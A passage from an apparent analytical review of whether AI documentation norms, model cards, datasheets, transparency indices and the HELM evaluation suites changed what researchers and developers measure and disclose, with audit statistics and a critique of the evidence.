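A value can also become more common without growing relative to other values. Suppose the share of abstracts that praise performance rises from 40% to 50%, while the share that mention fairness rises from 4% to 5%. Both shares have grown by a quarter, and fairness is still a tenth as common as performance. To show that priorities changed, Jiang and colleagues would have to find that integrity or openness grew faster than performance.

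They suggest that AI researchers have learned to state their values more clearly. Researchers may instead have learned to promote their work more. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) counted words associated with hype, including claims of novelty, importance and usefulness. These words rose from 1.10 per 100 words in NeurIPS abstracts in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, and rose more slowly in papers outside machine learning. Word lists for novelty or performance could easily pick up some of the same language. If researchers were promoting every aspect of their work more, most values would rise together, which is roughly what Jiang and colleagues found.

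In the datasheet for their labeled sentences, Jiang and colleagues warn against using the data to draw conclusions about full papers, because an abstract has room for only a few selling points. An author might test for bias in an appendix and never mention it in the abstract.

In *Research Borderlands* (2025), Bhatt, August and Antoniak looked for the same ten values in 81,178 introductions from 11 computing communities. They calculated how often sentences from each community expressed each value, then compared this profile with the average of the other communities using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions. The similarity was 0.97 for NLP and 0.88 for machine learning.

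Those scores depend mainly on the most common values, so they are weak evidence that NLP authors have much the same priorities as everyone else. If two communities each mentioned performance in 30% of sentences and novelty in 25%, but one mentioned fairness in 1% and the other in 3%, their similarity would still be above 0.99. Bhatt and colleagues also compared communities, not years, so their data can't show whether priorities changed over time.

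They interviewed ten researchers who write for several communities, and nine said that they reframe a paper's contributions when they move it from one community to another. One described a way of writing that affects whether "a paper with the same results gets accepted". These researchers had finished the work and were choosing which parts to praise. If authors can change the values in an introduction without changing the experiments, a rise in fairness language is poor evidence that anyone has started to optimize for fairness.

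### A growing specialty or a changed field

The main topics of papers are a better indication of what researchers pursue, since a group has usually spent months on a paper's main subject. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva mainly studied whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, but the classification is also the best available record of each topic's share of papers.

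Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. The share of ethics papers, which include work on fairness, privacy and accountability, stayed between 5% and 7%. Their number almost quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, but the conferences nearly tripled in size. At the machine learning and NLP conferences alone, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

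This counts against the claim that the norms changed research goals. Model cards, datasheets and impact statements were largely about fairness and social effects, but the share of papers on those subjects barely changed. The share on safety grew most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%, well after the conferences had introduced their forms. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), which reviews six years of a workshop on trustworthy NLP, links similar growth there to the arrival of large language models such as ChatGPT.

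However, Silva's data begin in 2020, two years after datasheets and model cards and the same year as the impact statement. If fairness research surged between 2017 and 2020, these figures would show only the plateau afterward.

Topic counts also miss the kind of change that most of the founders wanted, which was for authors working on translation or image recognition to check their models for bias as a matter of course. The share of all papers reporting a fairness result depends on two groups of authors:

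share reporting = f × r_s + (1 − f) × r_o

Here f is the proportion of papers by fairness specialists, r_s is how often specialists report a fairness result, and r_o is how often everyone else does. Suppose specialists always report one.

| | Specialist papers (f) | Reporting among other papers (r_o) | All papers reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 1% | 3.0% |
| The specialty grows | 6% | 1% | 6.9% |
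| Other authors adopt the metric | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |

The last two rows have the same total but describe different changes in the field. In the first, more researchers specialize in fairness, but someone building a translation system works as before. In the second, the specialty is no larger, but five times as many ordinary papers include a fairness result. The second change would probably do more for users, at least if authors acted on what they measured, because most people who build widely used models are not fairness specialists.

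Silva's method is deliberately poor at detecting it. After a first pass, a language model scored how central ethics or safety was to each of 8,374 candidate papers, and Silva dropped the 1,966 where it was only a side note. Many of these were probably false positives, because the first pass was broad, but others may have been ordinary papers with a sentence or two about bias. The score was also the least reliable label in the study, with a kappa of 0.46 between two language models, although a human reviewer usually agreed with the original model when the two differed. Silva put robustness and uncertainty in ordinary models into a separate category, so the trends are weak evidence about calibration.

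The figures suggest that neighboring specialties can grow without adopting each other's concerns. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts, and the safety figure hardly changed as the field expanded. Just 8 of 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned race. Some of the other papers may report results by racial group in the body, but their authors didn't think them important enough to mention in the abstract. If researchers who already study the harms of AI rarely take up fairness, it seems optimistic to expect much more from people working on speed or accuracy.

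The workshop review is more encouraging. The number of fairness papers stayed between two and seven a year, but earlier papers tended to measure bias alone, while recent ones examine how reducing bias affects performance or a model's ability to explain its answers. The review describes fairness as moving from a standalone objective to one constraint among several. A developer who accepts a lower score to meet a fairness constraint has used fairness to choose between models. Still, the workshop had only 30 fairness papers in six years, and its participants were already interested in trustworthiness.

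### What a before-and-after study would need

Language models have made it much easier to fill the gap left by existing counts. In the closest precedent, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 52,328 papers for signs of reproducibility, such as shared code. For each of five conferences, they fitted one trend line to the years before it introduced a checklist or similar guideline and another to the years after. They found that improvement had begun before the checklists, which comparing only the before and after averages would have hidden. Researchers could apply the same design to fairness results, calibration error or tests on unfamiliar data.

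A comparison group would strengthen the design. NeurIPS introduced its reproducibility checklist in 2019 and ICML waited until 2023, so two similar conferences had different rules for a few years. Suppose the share of papers with error bars rose from 30% to 50% at NeurIPS and from 30% to 45% at ICML. The checklist might then explain the 5-point difference between the two increases.

Even those 5 points would need careful interpretation. Authors who dislike forms can submit elsewhere, which would exaggerate the difference, and Coakley and colleagues could not rule this out. Spillover would shrink the difference, because authors often send a rejected paper to another conference, and an error bar added for NeurIPS may well remain in the ICML version. It would also help to track a property that the form leaves out. EMNLP's 2020 checklist had no item for calibration, so if reporting of calibration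 had risen there as fast as reporting of the listed items, the checklist would be an unlikely cause of either increase.

The mix of papers has changed too. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that by 2024, papers related to large language models made up more than 60% of papers at the main NLP conferences and around 20% at the general machine learning ones. Researchers test these models differently, so a rise in papers reporting toxicity results might only mean that more papers are about systems that write text. Corporate authorship has also grown. Among the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, the share with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008/09 to 55% in 2018/19. A fair comparison would follow papers on the same kind of task and separate fairness specialists from other researchers.

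Such a study would also need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% of ordinary papers, a researcher would need about 1,140 papers from before the rule and as many from after it, and considerably more with a comparison conference. Hutchinson and colleagues had 97 from ACL across five years. Software can read enough papers, but its flags are less reliable when the property is rare. If 2% of papers report a fairness result and the software wrongly flags 5% of the rest, false alarms will outnumber real cases by more than two to one, so someone would have to check the flagged papers by hand.

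Coders should read the methods and appendices as well as the abstract, and record how authors picked their final model. If authors report choosing settings by accuracy on a validation set, a fairness table at the end of the paper had no part in that choice. Few content analyses have recorded this detail, although it would best show whether researchers used a property to choose a model or only measured it.

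## What model and dataset documents disclose

A model card has a section for each topic, so anyone can see what its developer left out, whereas a paper can omit fairness without leaving an obvious gap. Researchers have audited tens of thousands of cards this way, along with dataset documentation and the reports that companies publish with new models.

An audit that counts filled sections can overstate or understate how much testing developers did, though. One developer may test a model for bias, dislike the result and leave the section blank. Another may test nothing and paste in a warning that all models can be biased. The audit would credit only the second. Auditors can catch some boilerplate by searching for stock phrases, but they usually can't detect unpublished tests without asking the developer.

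### Model cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* covers 74,970 models uploaded to Hugging Face by 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers searched each card for keywords to see which of the usual sections its developer had filled in.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
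|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The training section often lists settings such as batch size, which developers already have in their code and other engineers need to build on the model. The low figure for evaluation is more surprising, because developers would normally report accuracy there. Most of the developers who left out fairness also left out the headline score, so the omission is poor evidence that they cared more about accuracy. Many probably just wanted to upload a model with as little writing as possible.

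When developers did report results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test set instead of the disaggregated results that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

Of the 639 cards with an environmental impact section, 542 contained text that matched the template of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. A person may have written the section in the other 97, which make up 0.3% of all cards. The researchers welcomed the automatic entries because they make developers aware of their emissions. They may, but a developer who uses such a tool discloses a measurement without having decided to make one. The environmental impact and training sections became more common over time, while developers filled in the other sections less and less often.

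Limitations sections can also be less informative than they appear. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". A disclaimer may protect users, but writing one doesn't require any testing. About 30% of all filled limitations sections discussed weaknesses in the training data, and 27% discussed weaknesses in the model itself, such as biases or a maximum input length.

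A later audit shows how much boilerplate can inflate counts of risk documentation. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, collected 700,072 Hugging Face projects in June 2024 and kept the 456,545 that looked ready to use. Of these, 21.6% had a card with a heading for risks. Some software creates such headings automatically, with "More information needed" underneath. After the researchers removed the unfilled and automatically generated sections, only 2.2% of the models had any risk documentation. Even "ceremonial compliance" seems too strong a term for most of the removed sections, because the developer may never have looked at the heading.

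Using the same stricter approach, Chakraborti and colleagues found evaluations for 15.9% of usable models and carbon emissions for 0.7%. About 0.1%, or roughly 450 models, had all three kinds of information.

The two audits' figures for disclosure of limitations, 17.4% and then 2.2% two years later, are not directly comparable. The first is a share of cards, and the second is a share of usable models, including those without a card. As a share of all models, the earlier figure is about 7.5%. The remaining gap could easily come from the stricter treatment of templates or from the huge number of new users who joined the site between the audits.

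Chakraborti and colleagues also examined whether the same developers document both evaluation and risks. They had complete information on 7,093 models. (The abstract gives 7,903, but the methods section and the regression, which uses 7,092 models after removing one outlier, confirm the lower number.) After adjusting for features such as model size, team size and popularity, they found that models with a documented evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having documented risks.

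Models with documented carbon emissions had almost nine times the odds of having documented risks. Measuring emissions doesn't reveal bias, so this association is hard to explain by developers finding risks through testing and then recording them. The simpler explanation is that some developers fill in forms more thoroughly than others. If so, better documentation may partly identify developers who were already conscientious rather than make developers more conscientious.

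### High scorers on a leaderboard

A leaderboard is a better place to look for competition between accuracy and other properties, because every developer on it has already put some effort into accuracy. Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard ran from May 2023 to June 2024 and ranked language models by their average score on six benchmarks. Chakraborti and colleagues had enough information to analyze 789 entries.

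Higher-scoring models were less likely to have documented risks. For each standard deviation of extra accuracy, the odds of documentation were 53.4% lower, after adjustment for model size, team size and other features. About 8.7% of the leaderboard models had documented risks. A model with that average chance of documentation would have about a 4.3% chance if it were one standard deviation more accurate.

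The divided-effort model predicts this pattern, because a developer who gains more from a higher rank has less reason to spend time on anything else. But the evidence for that explanation is weak. Only about 70 of the 789 models had documented risks, so a few dozen developers could greatly affect the estimate. Larger models and those from larger teams were more likely to have risk documentation, which we wouldn't expect if serious competitors simply neglected it. Some developers of high-scoring models may also have adapted another developer's model and assumed that the original card covered the risks.

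More than 7,000 models had completed all six benchmarks, but the analysis left out most of them because some information was missing, often about the training data, so the developers of the remaining models were probably more open than average. A model with no risk section could also be safer than one with a long list of warnings, so even a causal effect on documentation would not prove that competition made models worse.

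Hugging Face keeps a dated history of the files in each project, so auditors could check whether a developer added the model card's risk section before or after uploading the final version of the model. If the section came first, writing the card could have affected the model, although a late section would not prove that the developer had ignored risks until then.

### Dataset cards and data papers

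People who share datasets on Hugging Face also fill in cards, using a template with five main sections. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, leaving 7,433 to study. All five sections had some content in 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, but in only 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

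The 82 most downloaded datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads, so the typical download probably came with a complete dataset card. Good documentation may have helped those datasets become popular, or their creators may have improved the cards after many people started using them.

A complete card can still contain very little about harm. In the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text, or 21 words in a 1,000-word card. The description and the data structure together took up about 70%. Length is a crude measure, since listing every field in a dataset takes up space without requiring much thought, but it is hard to discuss three difficult subjects in a sentence or two. Across the whole site, the section averaged 98 words when it had any content, and some creators gave specific warnings, such as that women were underrepresented in a collection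 of speech recordings.

Dataset creators also publish data papers, articles that describe a dataset. Researchers can use them to compare authors whom organizers had encouraged to use the new documents with authors elsewhere. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, used a language model to analyze 4,041 data papers from two general science journals and 232 from the NeurIPS datasets track. NeurIPS encourages authors in that track to attach documentation based on datasheets or similar templates, and 91% of the NeurIPS papers had such an attachment.

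| Papers that included | Science journals | NeurIPS datasets track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalize | 8.1% | 65.1% |
| Social concerns (for data about people) | 12.4% | 58.4% |
| Plans for maintaining the dataset | 0.4% | 53.9% |
| A profile of the people who collected the data | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| A profile of the people who labeled the data | 3.6% | 2.2% |

The first three rows are probably the clearest sign in any of these audits that a reporting norm changed what authors disclose. Machine learning researchers might discuss generalization and bias more than biologists or geologists do regardless of the rules, but it is less obvious why they would be over a hundred times as likely to describe a maintenance plan. Datasheets include explicit questions about maintenance. The journals' authors were just as willing to disclose what their own journals asked for, and around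 97% described recommended uses of the data and how they had collected it.

The NeurIPS track opened in 2021 with its documentation policy already in place, so there are no earlier NeurIPS papers to compare against. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues also recorded only whether the information was present, and they describe much of the NeurIPS documentation as sparse.

Recent documentation frameworks ask who collected and labeled the data, because a labeler's background can affect judgments such as whether a comment is offensive. The last two rows show that almost nobody gave this information at either kind of venue. Authors can write about limitations or maintenance just before a deadline, but they can't describe the labelers unless they asked them about themselves months earlier. The missing profiles suggest that many authors read the questions only after collecting their data, which Gebru and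 colleagues had hoped to prevent. Privacy concerns or the use of outside contractors could also explain some of the gaps.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) argues that a more basic weakness of the templates is that a datasheet describes a dataset without measuring its quality. An author can explain in perfect detail how people labeled the data even if the labels are bad. The paper also argues that conferences enforce their rules inconsistently and that the checks could become "mere procedural formalities". It proposes scoring datasets on ten aspects of quality, such as whether anyone checked the labels and how.

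Winata and colleagues had experts try the scheme on 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track between 2022 and 2024. Rejected papers included guidelines for labelers about as often as accepted ones. The researchers see this as evidence that the conference's policy reached every author. It also suggests that including the guidelines did little to help a paper get accepted, although 100 papers are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

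The comparison between conferences is also ambiguous. CVPR, which did not promote datasheets, consistently had the lowest share of dataset papers with labeling guidelines or quality checks. But ICML and ICLR (another large general conference) did better than CVPR without requiring datasheets either. Something besides the rules must be involved, perhaps the customs of computer vision researchers.

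The trial also suggests how often auditors make mistakes. A second expert checked each paper's labels, but 26% of the 100 that the team re-examined with a language model's help were still wrong. Errors on that scale could easily produce the gap between 3.6% and 2.2% for profiles of labelers, but could not produce the one between 8% and 65% for generalization limits.

### What developers report when they release a model

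Many people who upload to Hugging Face work alone and have little time for documentation. The companies that build the most widely used models have more staff and more public scrutiny, so their reports are a fairer test of whether the norms took hold. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected release reports for 186 models, mostly from companies, and 248 later sources, most of them third-party studies and leaderboards. They looked for seven social impacts:

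- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance between groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators

Each report received a score from 0 to 3 for each impact. A 0 meant the developer reported no evaluation, and a 1 meant a vague statement such as "we check for bias". A 2 meant concrete results with little explanation, and a 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand how the developer obtained them. For environmental impact and financial cost, developers could earn a point just by listing hardware or computing time that others could use to make an estimate.

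First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports averaged 2.64. This comparison is unfair to the developers, because Reuel and colleagues found third-party studies by searching for each impact. A researcher who publishes a paper on bias is bound to have evaluated bias, while a company's release report gets a zero for every subject it omits. The 0.77 also seems to include evaluations that developers published after release, since the study's quarterly figures imply an average of about 0.56 for release reports alone.

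A fairer comparison excludes the zeros. With 186 reports and seven impacts, developers had 1,302 opportunities to report something and used 429 of them (33%), scoring about 1.7 on average. So even when developers addressed a subject, they gave about a point less detail than outsiders, roughly the difference between a result with an explanation and one without.

The largest gap in release reports was the working conditions of labelers and moderators, which 92% of reports omitted and no third-party evaluation covered. Privacy was missing from 83% of reports, bias from 67% and sensitive content from 50%. Outside researchers are least able to fill the largest gap, because they can test a company's model for bias but can't find out what it paid its moderators.

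Release reports also became less detailed over time. The study's quarterly averages, combined into years and weighted by the number of models, look like this:

| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content | All seven impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

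Quarterly scores show larger changes but are less reliable. The environmental score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, but the first figure comes from only four models. The bias score fell from 1.5 to 0.23 between the third quarters of 2022 and 2024, then recovered to 1.09 a year later. Three thorough reports among the 11 models in that last quarter would be enough to produce the whole rise from the previous quarter's 0.32, so it is too early to call it a change of direction.

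Some established companies cut back on reporting, though part of the overall decline could also come from new developers who never reported much. Meta gave detailed bias evaluations for its earlier models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vague ones for the most recent model in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. These companies had already shown they could run and report these tests, so inexperience can't explain their cutbacks.

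Model cards were better known in 2025 than in 2022, and release reports had become a routine part of launching a model, but developers were using them to report less about social impacts. This fits poorly with the view that reporting norms gradually become habits.

### Why developers leave things out

To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked for companies, two for nonprofits, two for universities and one for a civil society organization. The researchers found them through professional contacts. Under the interview guide, interviewers showed charts of the trends before asking for explanations. The answers are therefore informed opinions about a pattern the interviewees had just seen, and may not represent the industry.

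Several of the answers were about money and risk. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This answer is more useful than most audit evidence because it concerns whether the tests happen at all. It also fits the divided-effort model. Another interviewee said businesses worry about toxic output because it could damage their reputation, a risk less closely tied to bias and unequal performance. This may be why sensitive content got the most consistent attention.

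Some described a reluctance to publish. The same employee who talked about product adoption said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies avoided reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad.

A third group of answers concerned practical difficulties. Interviewees said that most social impacts had no good standard test and that designing one took a lot of time. Sensitive content was easier to evaluate because developers had a clearer idea of what to measure. Energy use can be hard to report even for developers who want to, since some cloud providers will not disclose where their data centers are. These obstacles probably explain much of the lack of reporting on privacy and labor, but not the decline in environmental reporting, which developers had managed in earlier years.

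The interviews don't make clear how much work developers did but didn't report in the sections they left blank. Suppose 60 out of 100 developers test for bias and half of them publish the results, so that 30 reports cover it. If only 20 reports cover it the next year, the number of developers who test may have fallen to 40, with half still publishing, or 60 may still be testing, with only a third publishing. An auditor would see the same drop in both cases, but developers would have changed what they work on only in the first.

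There are signs that both happen. The remark about product adoption suggests that nobody ran the tests, and the one about downplaying bias suggests that companies would rather not discuss the subject. Developers also publish some information late. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and its fairness results became available a year and a half later. Environmental information for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out between about six months and a year and a half after release. An audit on launch day would have marked this information as missing, and many users had already chosen a model by the time it was published.

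Developers could easily clear up some of this confusion by stating when they did not run a test, but Reuel and colleagues found no report that did this. The Responsible NLP checklist requires an explanation for a "no", but model cards don't require one for a blank.

### Company rankings and shared benchmarks

The broader Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, including their data, computing power, labor practices, evaluations and policies for users. It also ranks the companies, and for a while this pressure seemed to increase disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the organizers began asking companies to submit their own reports. Every company assessed in both years published something new, and on average companies released new information on 16.6 indicators. Some set up internal procedures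 just for the index.

The improvement did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69. Some of the fall comes from changes to the index, including revised indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, which shared the lowest score of 14. But several companies from the previous edition also lost points: Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

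Even those figures are not fully comparable. Mistral and Anthropic had supplied reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves, which probably lowered both companies' scores. That can't explain the lower scores at Meta and OpenAI, although the new indicators might. The best evidence of a real decline in disclosure is a company that stopped disclosing a particular fact. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained one of the three highest scorers.

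Companies seem to respond to the index without caring much about ranking first. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The top three companies (IBM with 95, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, which would fit the theory that disclosure works when readers act on it, but three companies are little evidence. The index also rewards openness rather than good results, so IBM could earn 95 points for a thoroughly documented model that treated some groups badly.

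Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares the results that developers published for leading models. Almost all developers reported scores on capability tests such as MMLU, which covers academic knowledge, and SWE-bench, which covers programming. Few reported scores on tests of what the report calls responsible AI, including safety, fairness and factuality. According to the trade site AI News, most entries in the report's table of these tests are empty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the tests, and GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which tests how models respond to harmful requests.

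Companies have also withheld what other researchers would need to reproduce their work. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, which draws on the same Stanford report, reports that 80 out of 95 models released in 2025 came without training code.

A company with an empty entry in the benchmark table may still have run safety tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published risk evaluations, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. It would explain both findings if companies mostly use their own tests. A test designed for a company's own products may find problems that a public benchmark misses, but, as with model cards, it gives customers and rivals no common number to compare.

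## What became of holistic evaluation suites

HELM was the most ambitious attempt to give customers and rivals comparable scores for several properties of a model. The Stanford team behind it ran all the tests itself, so it did not have to persuade developers to report anything. The team maintained the project for three and a half years but dropped most of the properties other than accuracy from the main leaderboard after the first version.

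### How HELM worked in 2022

Before HELM, the average model had public results on only 17.9% of the suite's 16 core scenarios, and some models had none. Liang and colleagues raised the average to 96% by testing 30 models under the same conditions. This took 4,939 runs, about 19,500 GPU hours and $38,001 in fees for access to commercial models.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" covered seven properties and 16 scenarios, and scored 98 of the 112 possible combinations, or 87.5%. Eight of the 14 gaps were for bias and toxicity on multiple-choice tests, where a model writes no text that could be biased or toxic. The other six were for calibration, robustness and fairness on two summarization tests, where it is hard to say, for example, how a good summary should change when someone alters the article.

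Liang and colleagues chose properties that outsiders could measure through a model's ordinary interface, without knowing how the developer had built it. They also preferred methods that worked on almost any dataset, even though these might be less precise than specialized ones.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, using ten bins of equal size. They also measured accuracy on the 10% of answers in which each model was most confident. A model that overstates its confidence by 20 points on every question has a high calibration error but can still score well on this second measure. Such a model would be useful to a company that wanted to send only the least certain answers to a human.

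"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" tested robustness by making small changes to each question that preserved its meaning, such as typos, contractions and synonyms. It scored the model on its worst result across the versions, so a single typo could lose a model all credit for a question. For two datasets, it also used questions that other researchers had rewritten to change the correct answer, to check whether the model's answer changed too.

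For its main fairness test, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models rewrote questions from Standard American English into African American English, or swapped words for gender or race, and took the worst result. Where a dataset recorded which group each example came from or described, the paper also compared accuracy between groups, but most datasets had no such information.

### What the later versions left out

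Liang, Mai and colleagues introduced a smaller suite, *HELM Lite*, in December 2023. They called the original HELM "quite heavyweight" and lightened the new one by running each test once instead of three times. It covered only capabilities, meaning how well models perform tasks, but added medicine, law and translation.

HELM Lite dropped the original HELM suite's robustness and fairness tests because their scores had closely tracked accuracy, at least for the simple tests that suite used. It also dropped calibration because many newer models no longer revealed the probabilities behind their answers. The HELM Lite announcement promised a separate safety benchmark but gave no specific reason for leaving out efficiency.

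| Date | Suite or change | What the team scored | Overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | HELM, later renamed HELM Classic | Seven properties on 16 core scenarios | Mean win rate |
| December 2023 | HELM Lite | Capabilities | Mean win rate |
| November 2024 | HELM Safety | Six kinds of risk | Mean score |
| March 2025 | HELM Capabilities | Five capabilities | Mean score |
| June 2026 | Maintenance mode | No new results | None |

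*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) tested 24 models on five existing benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It examined harmful behavior much more thoroughly than the original toxicity scores, which had been low for nearly every model. With a separate ranking, a developer can also come first in safety.

But separating safety from capability went against one of HELM's founding ideas. In 2022, Liang and colleagues criticized other benchmarks for moving everything except accuracy to special datasets, which makes trade-offs hard to see. Someone who looked only at HELM Lite would see no sign that a high-scoring model had a safety problem.

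Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) returned to measuring general performance with HELM Capabilities. Stanford CRFM (2025) tested 22 models on general knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics. It chose one benchmark for each, preferring recent ones on which the best models still had room to improve.

Some later leaderboards had company partners. Stanford CRFM worked with the luxury group LVMH on a test of how well models handle long documents, and with Arabic.AI on *HELM Arabic* (2025), where Arabic.AI's own model came first. CRFM published every question and response, so others can check the result, but it would be more convincing without the partnership.

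HELM Arabic included one safety benchmark among its seven and averaged all the scores. With equal weights, a model that scored ten points lower on safety would lose only about 1.4 points overall. A developer trying to move up that ranking would have little reason to concentrate on safety unless it was unusually easy to improve.

HELM stopped adding features and leaderboard results on 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers still fix serious bugs when they have time, and outsiders can contribute code for well-known models and tests. Some existing tests may stop working as companies retire models or change their interfaces. The policy does not explain the decision. It mentions a "lack of bandwidth" only as the reason maintainers can't support research collaborations, so we can't tell whether funding, staffing or falling interest was responsible.

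The other metrics did not disappear completely. The project's front page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists efficiency, bias and toxicity among what researchers can measure with the software. The related suites for image generators and for models that interpret images also kept bias, fairness and robustness. The retreat from these metrics was clearest on the main language model leaderboards, which developers probably watched most closely.

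### Were the extra metrics redundant?

The team arguably lost little by dropping robustness and fairness. Liang and colleagues had found that both correlated strongly with accuracy in every scenario. If all three metrics rank the models in nearly the same order, a user choosing a model learns little from the extra two, and testing several versions of every question is expensive.

However, some of the correlation comes from how the scores are defined. A model usually has to answer the original question correctly before it can answer every altered version correctly, so a more accurate model tends to get a higher robustness score. Suppose a large model answers 80% of the original questions correctly but 68% once the typos are included, while a small model goes from 60% to 57%. The large model has the higher robustness score, but it loses 15% of its correct answers to trivial changes, while the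 small model loses 5%.

The 30 models also varied widely in ability, which tends to strengthen a correlation. Height predicts reading ability well among children aged 4 to 14, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds. Similarly, robustness could correlate with accuracy across all 30 models and still differ a lot among the two or three that a customer is considering.

Liang and colleagues also found exceptions. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia was the third most accurate at answering questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% on the robustness test. Meta's OPT model detected toxic comments about equally well whether they mentioned Black people (51.3%) or White people (50.8%). With small changes to the text, its accuracy fell to 8.8% for comments mentioning Black people and 24.3% for those mentioning White people. OPT was barely better than guessing even before these changes, so it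 was unsuitable for this task, but the original accuracy scores alone would not have shown this gap between the groups.

The redundancy argument doesn't apply to calibration or social bias. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on one test of everyday reasoning but better calibrated on a test of elementary science. On a test with ambiguous questions about social groups, only the three most accurate models had biases that matched common prejudices.

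Hidden probabilities made calibration harder to measure, but there are ways around this. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a very difficult academic test, asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and reported calibration error as well as accuracy. Stated confidence is not the same as the internal probabilities that HELM used, though it may be more relevant to someone reading a chatbot's answer. Third-party evaluators still depend on developers, who can make a property harder to measure by changing what their interface reveals.

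A harder robustness test can change how models rank. Kaiyom and colleagues compared nine models on ordinary harmful requests and on requests with added text designed to defeat their safeguards. The added text lowered scores by 25.9% on average. Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the ordinary requests (0.913 to 0.849) but lower on the modified ones (0.625 to 0.765). These attacks are much more severe than typos, so the result does not contradict HELM's original correlation, but it does suggest that the original tests covered only a mild form of robustness.

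Kearns (2026) argues that language model researchers often report a benchmark result as if it were the underlying capability. A HELM fairness score mostly measured whether a model stayed accurate when the dialect changed or a few words were swapped. The close relationship between that score and accuracy is therefore poor evidence that better models are also fairer in a broader sense.

The evidence better supports the view that HELM's simple tests measured too little than the view that the properties were redundant. Dropping those tests may still have been a sensible way to save money. But a suite meant to influence research goals shouldn't stop reporting a property just because it correlates with accuracy among existing models. Researchers might be able to improve robustness without improving accuracy, and they have less reason to try if the leaderboard shows only accuracy.

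### How the ranking method can change the winner

HELM's team also had to decide how to combine results from different tasks. For HELM Classic and HELM Lite, they used the mean win rate. For each task, they calculated the share of other models that a given model beat, then averaged those shares across tasks:

mean win rate = average over tasks of (models beaten / other models in the comparison)

This avoids averaging scores with different units. Liang and colleagues considered a simple average "dubious semantically" for that reason, but they also warned that a win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding new models can even reverse the order of two existing ones, as in this example:

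| Models compared | Task 1, best to worst | Task 2, best to worst | Mean win rate of A | Mean win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A, B, C | B, C, A | (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50 | (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 |
| Five | A, D, E, B, C | B, C, A, D, E | (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 | (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625 |

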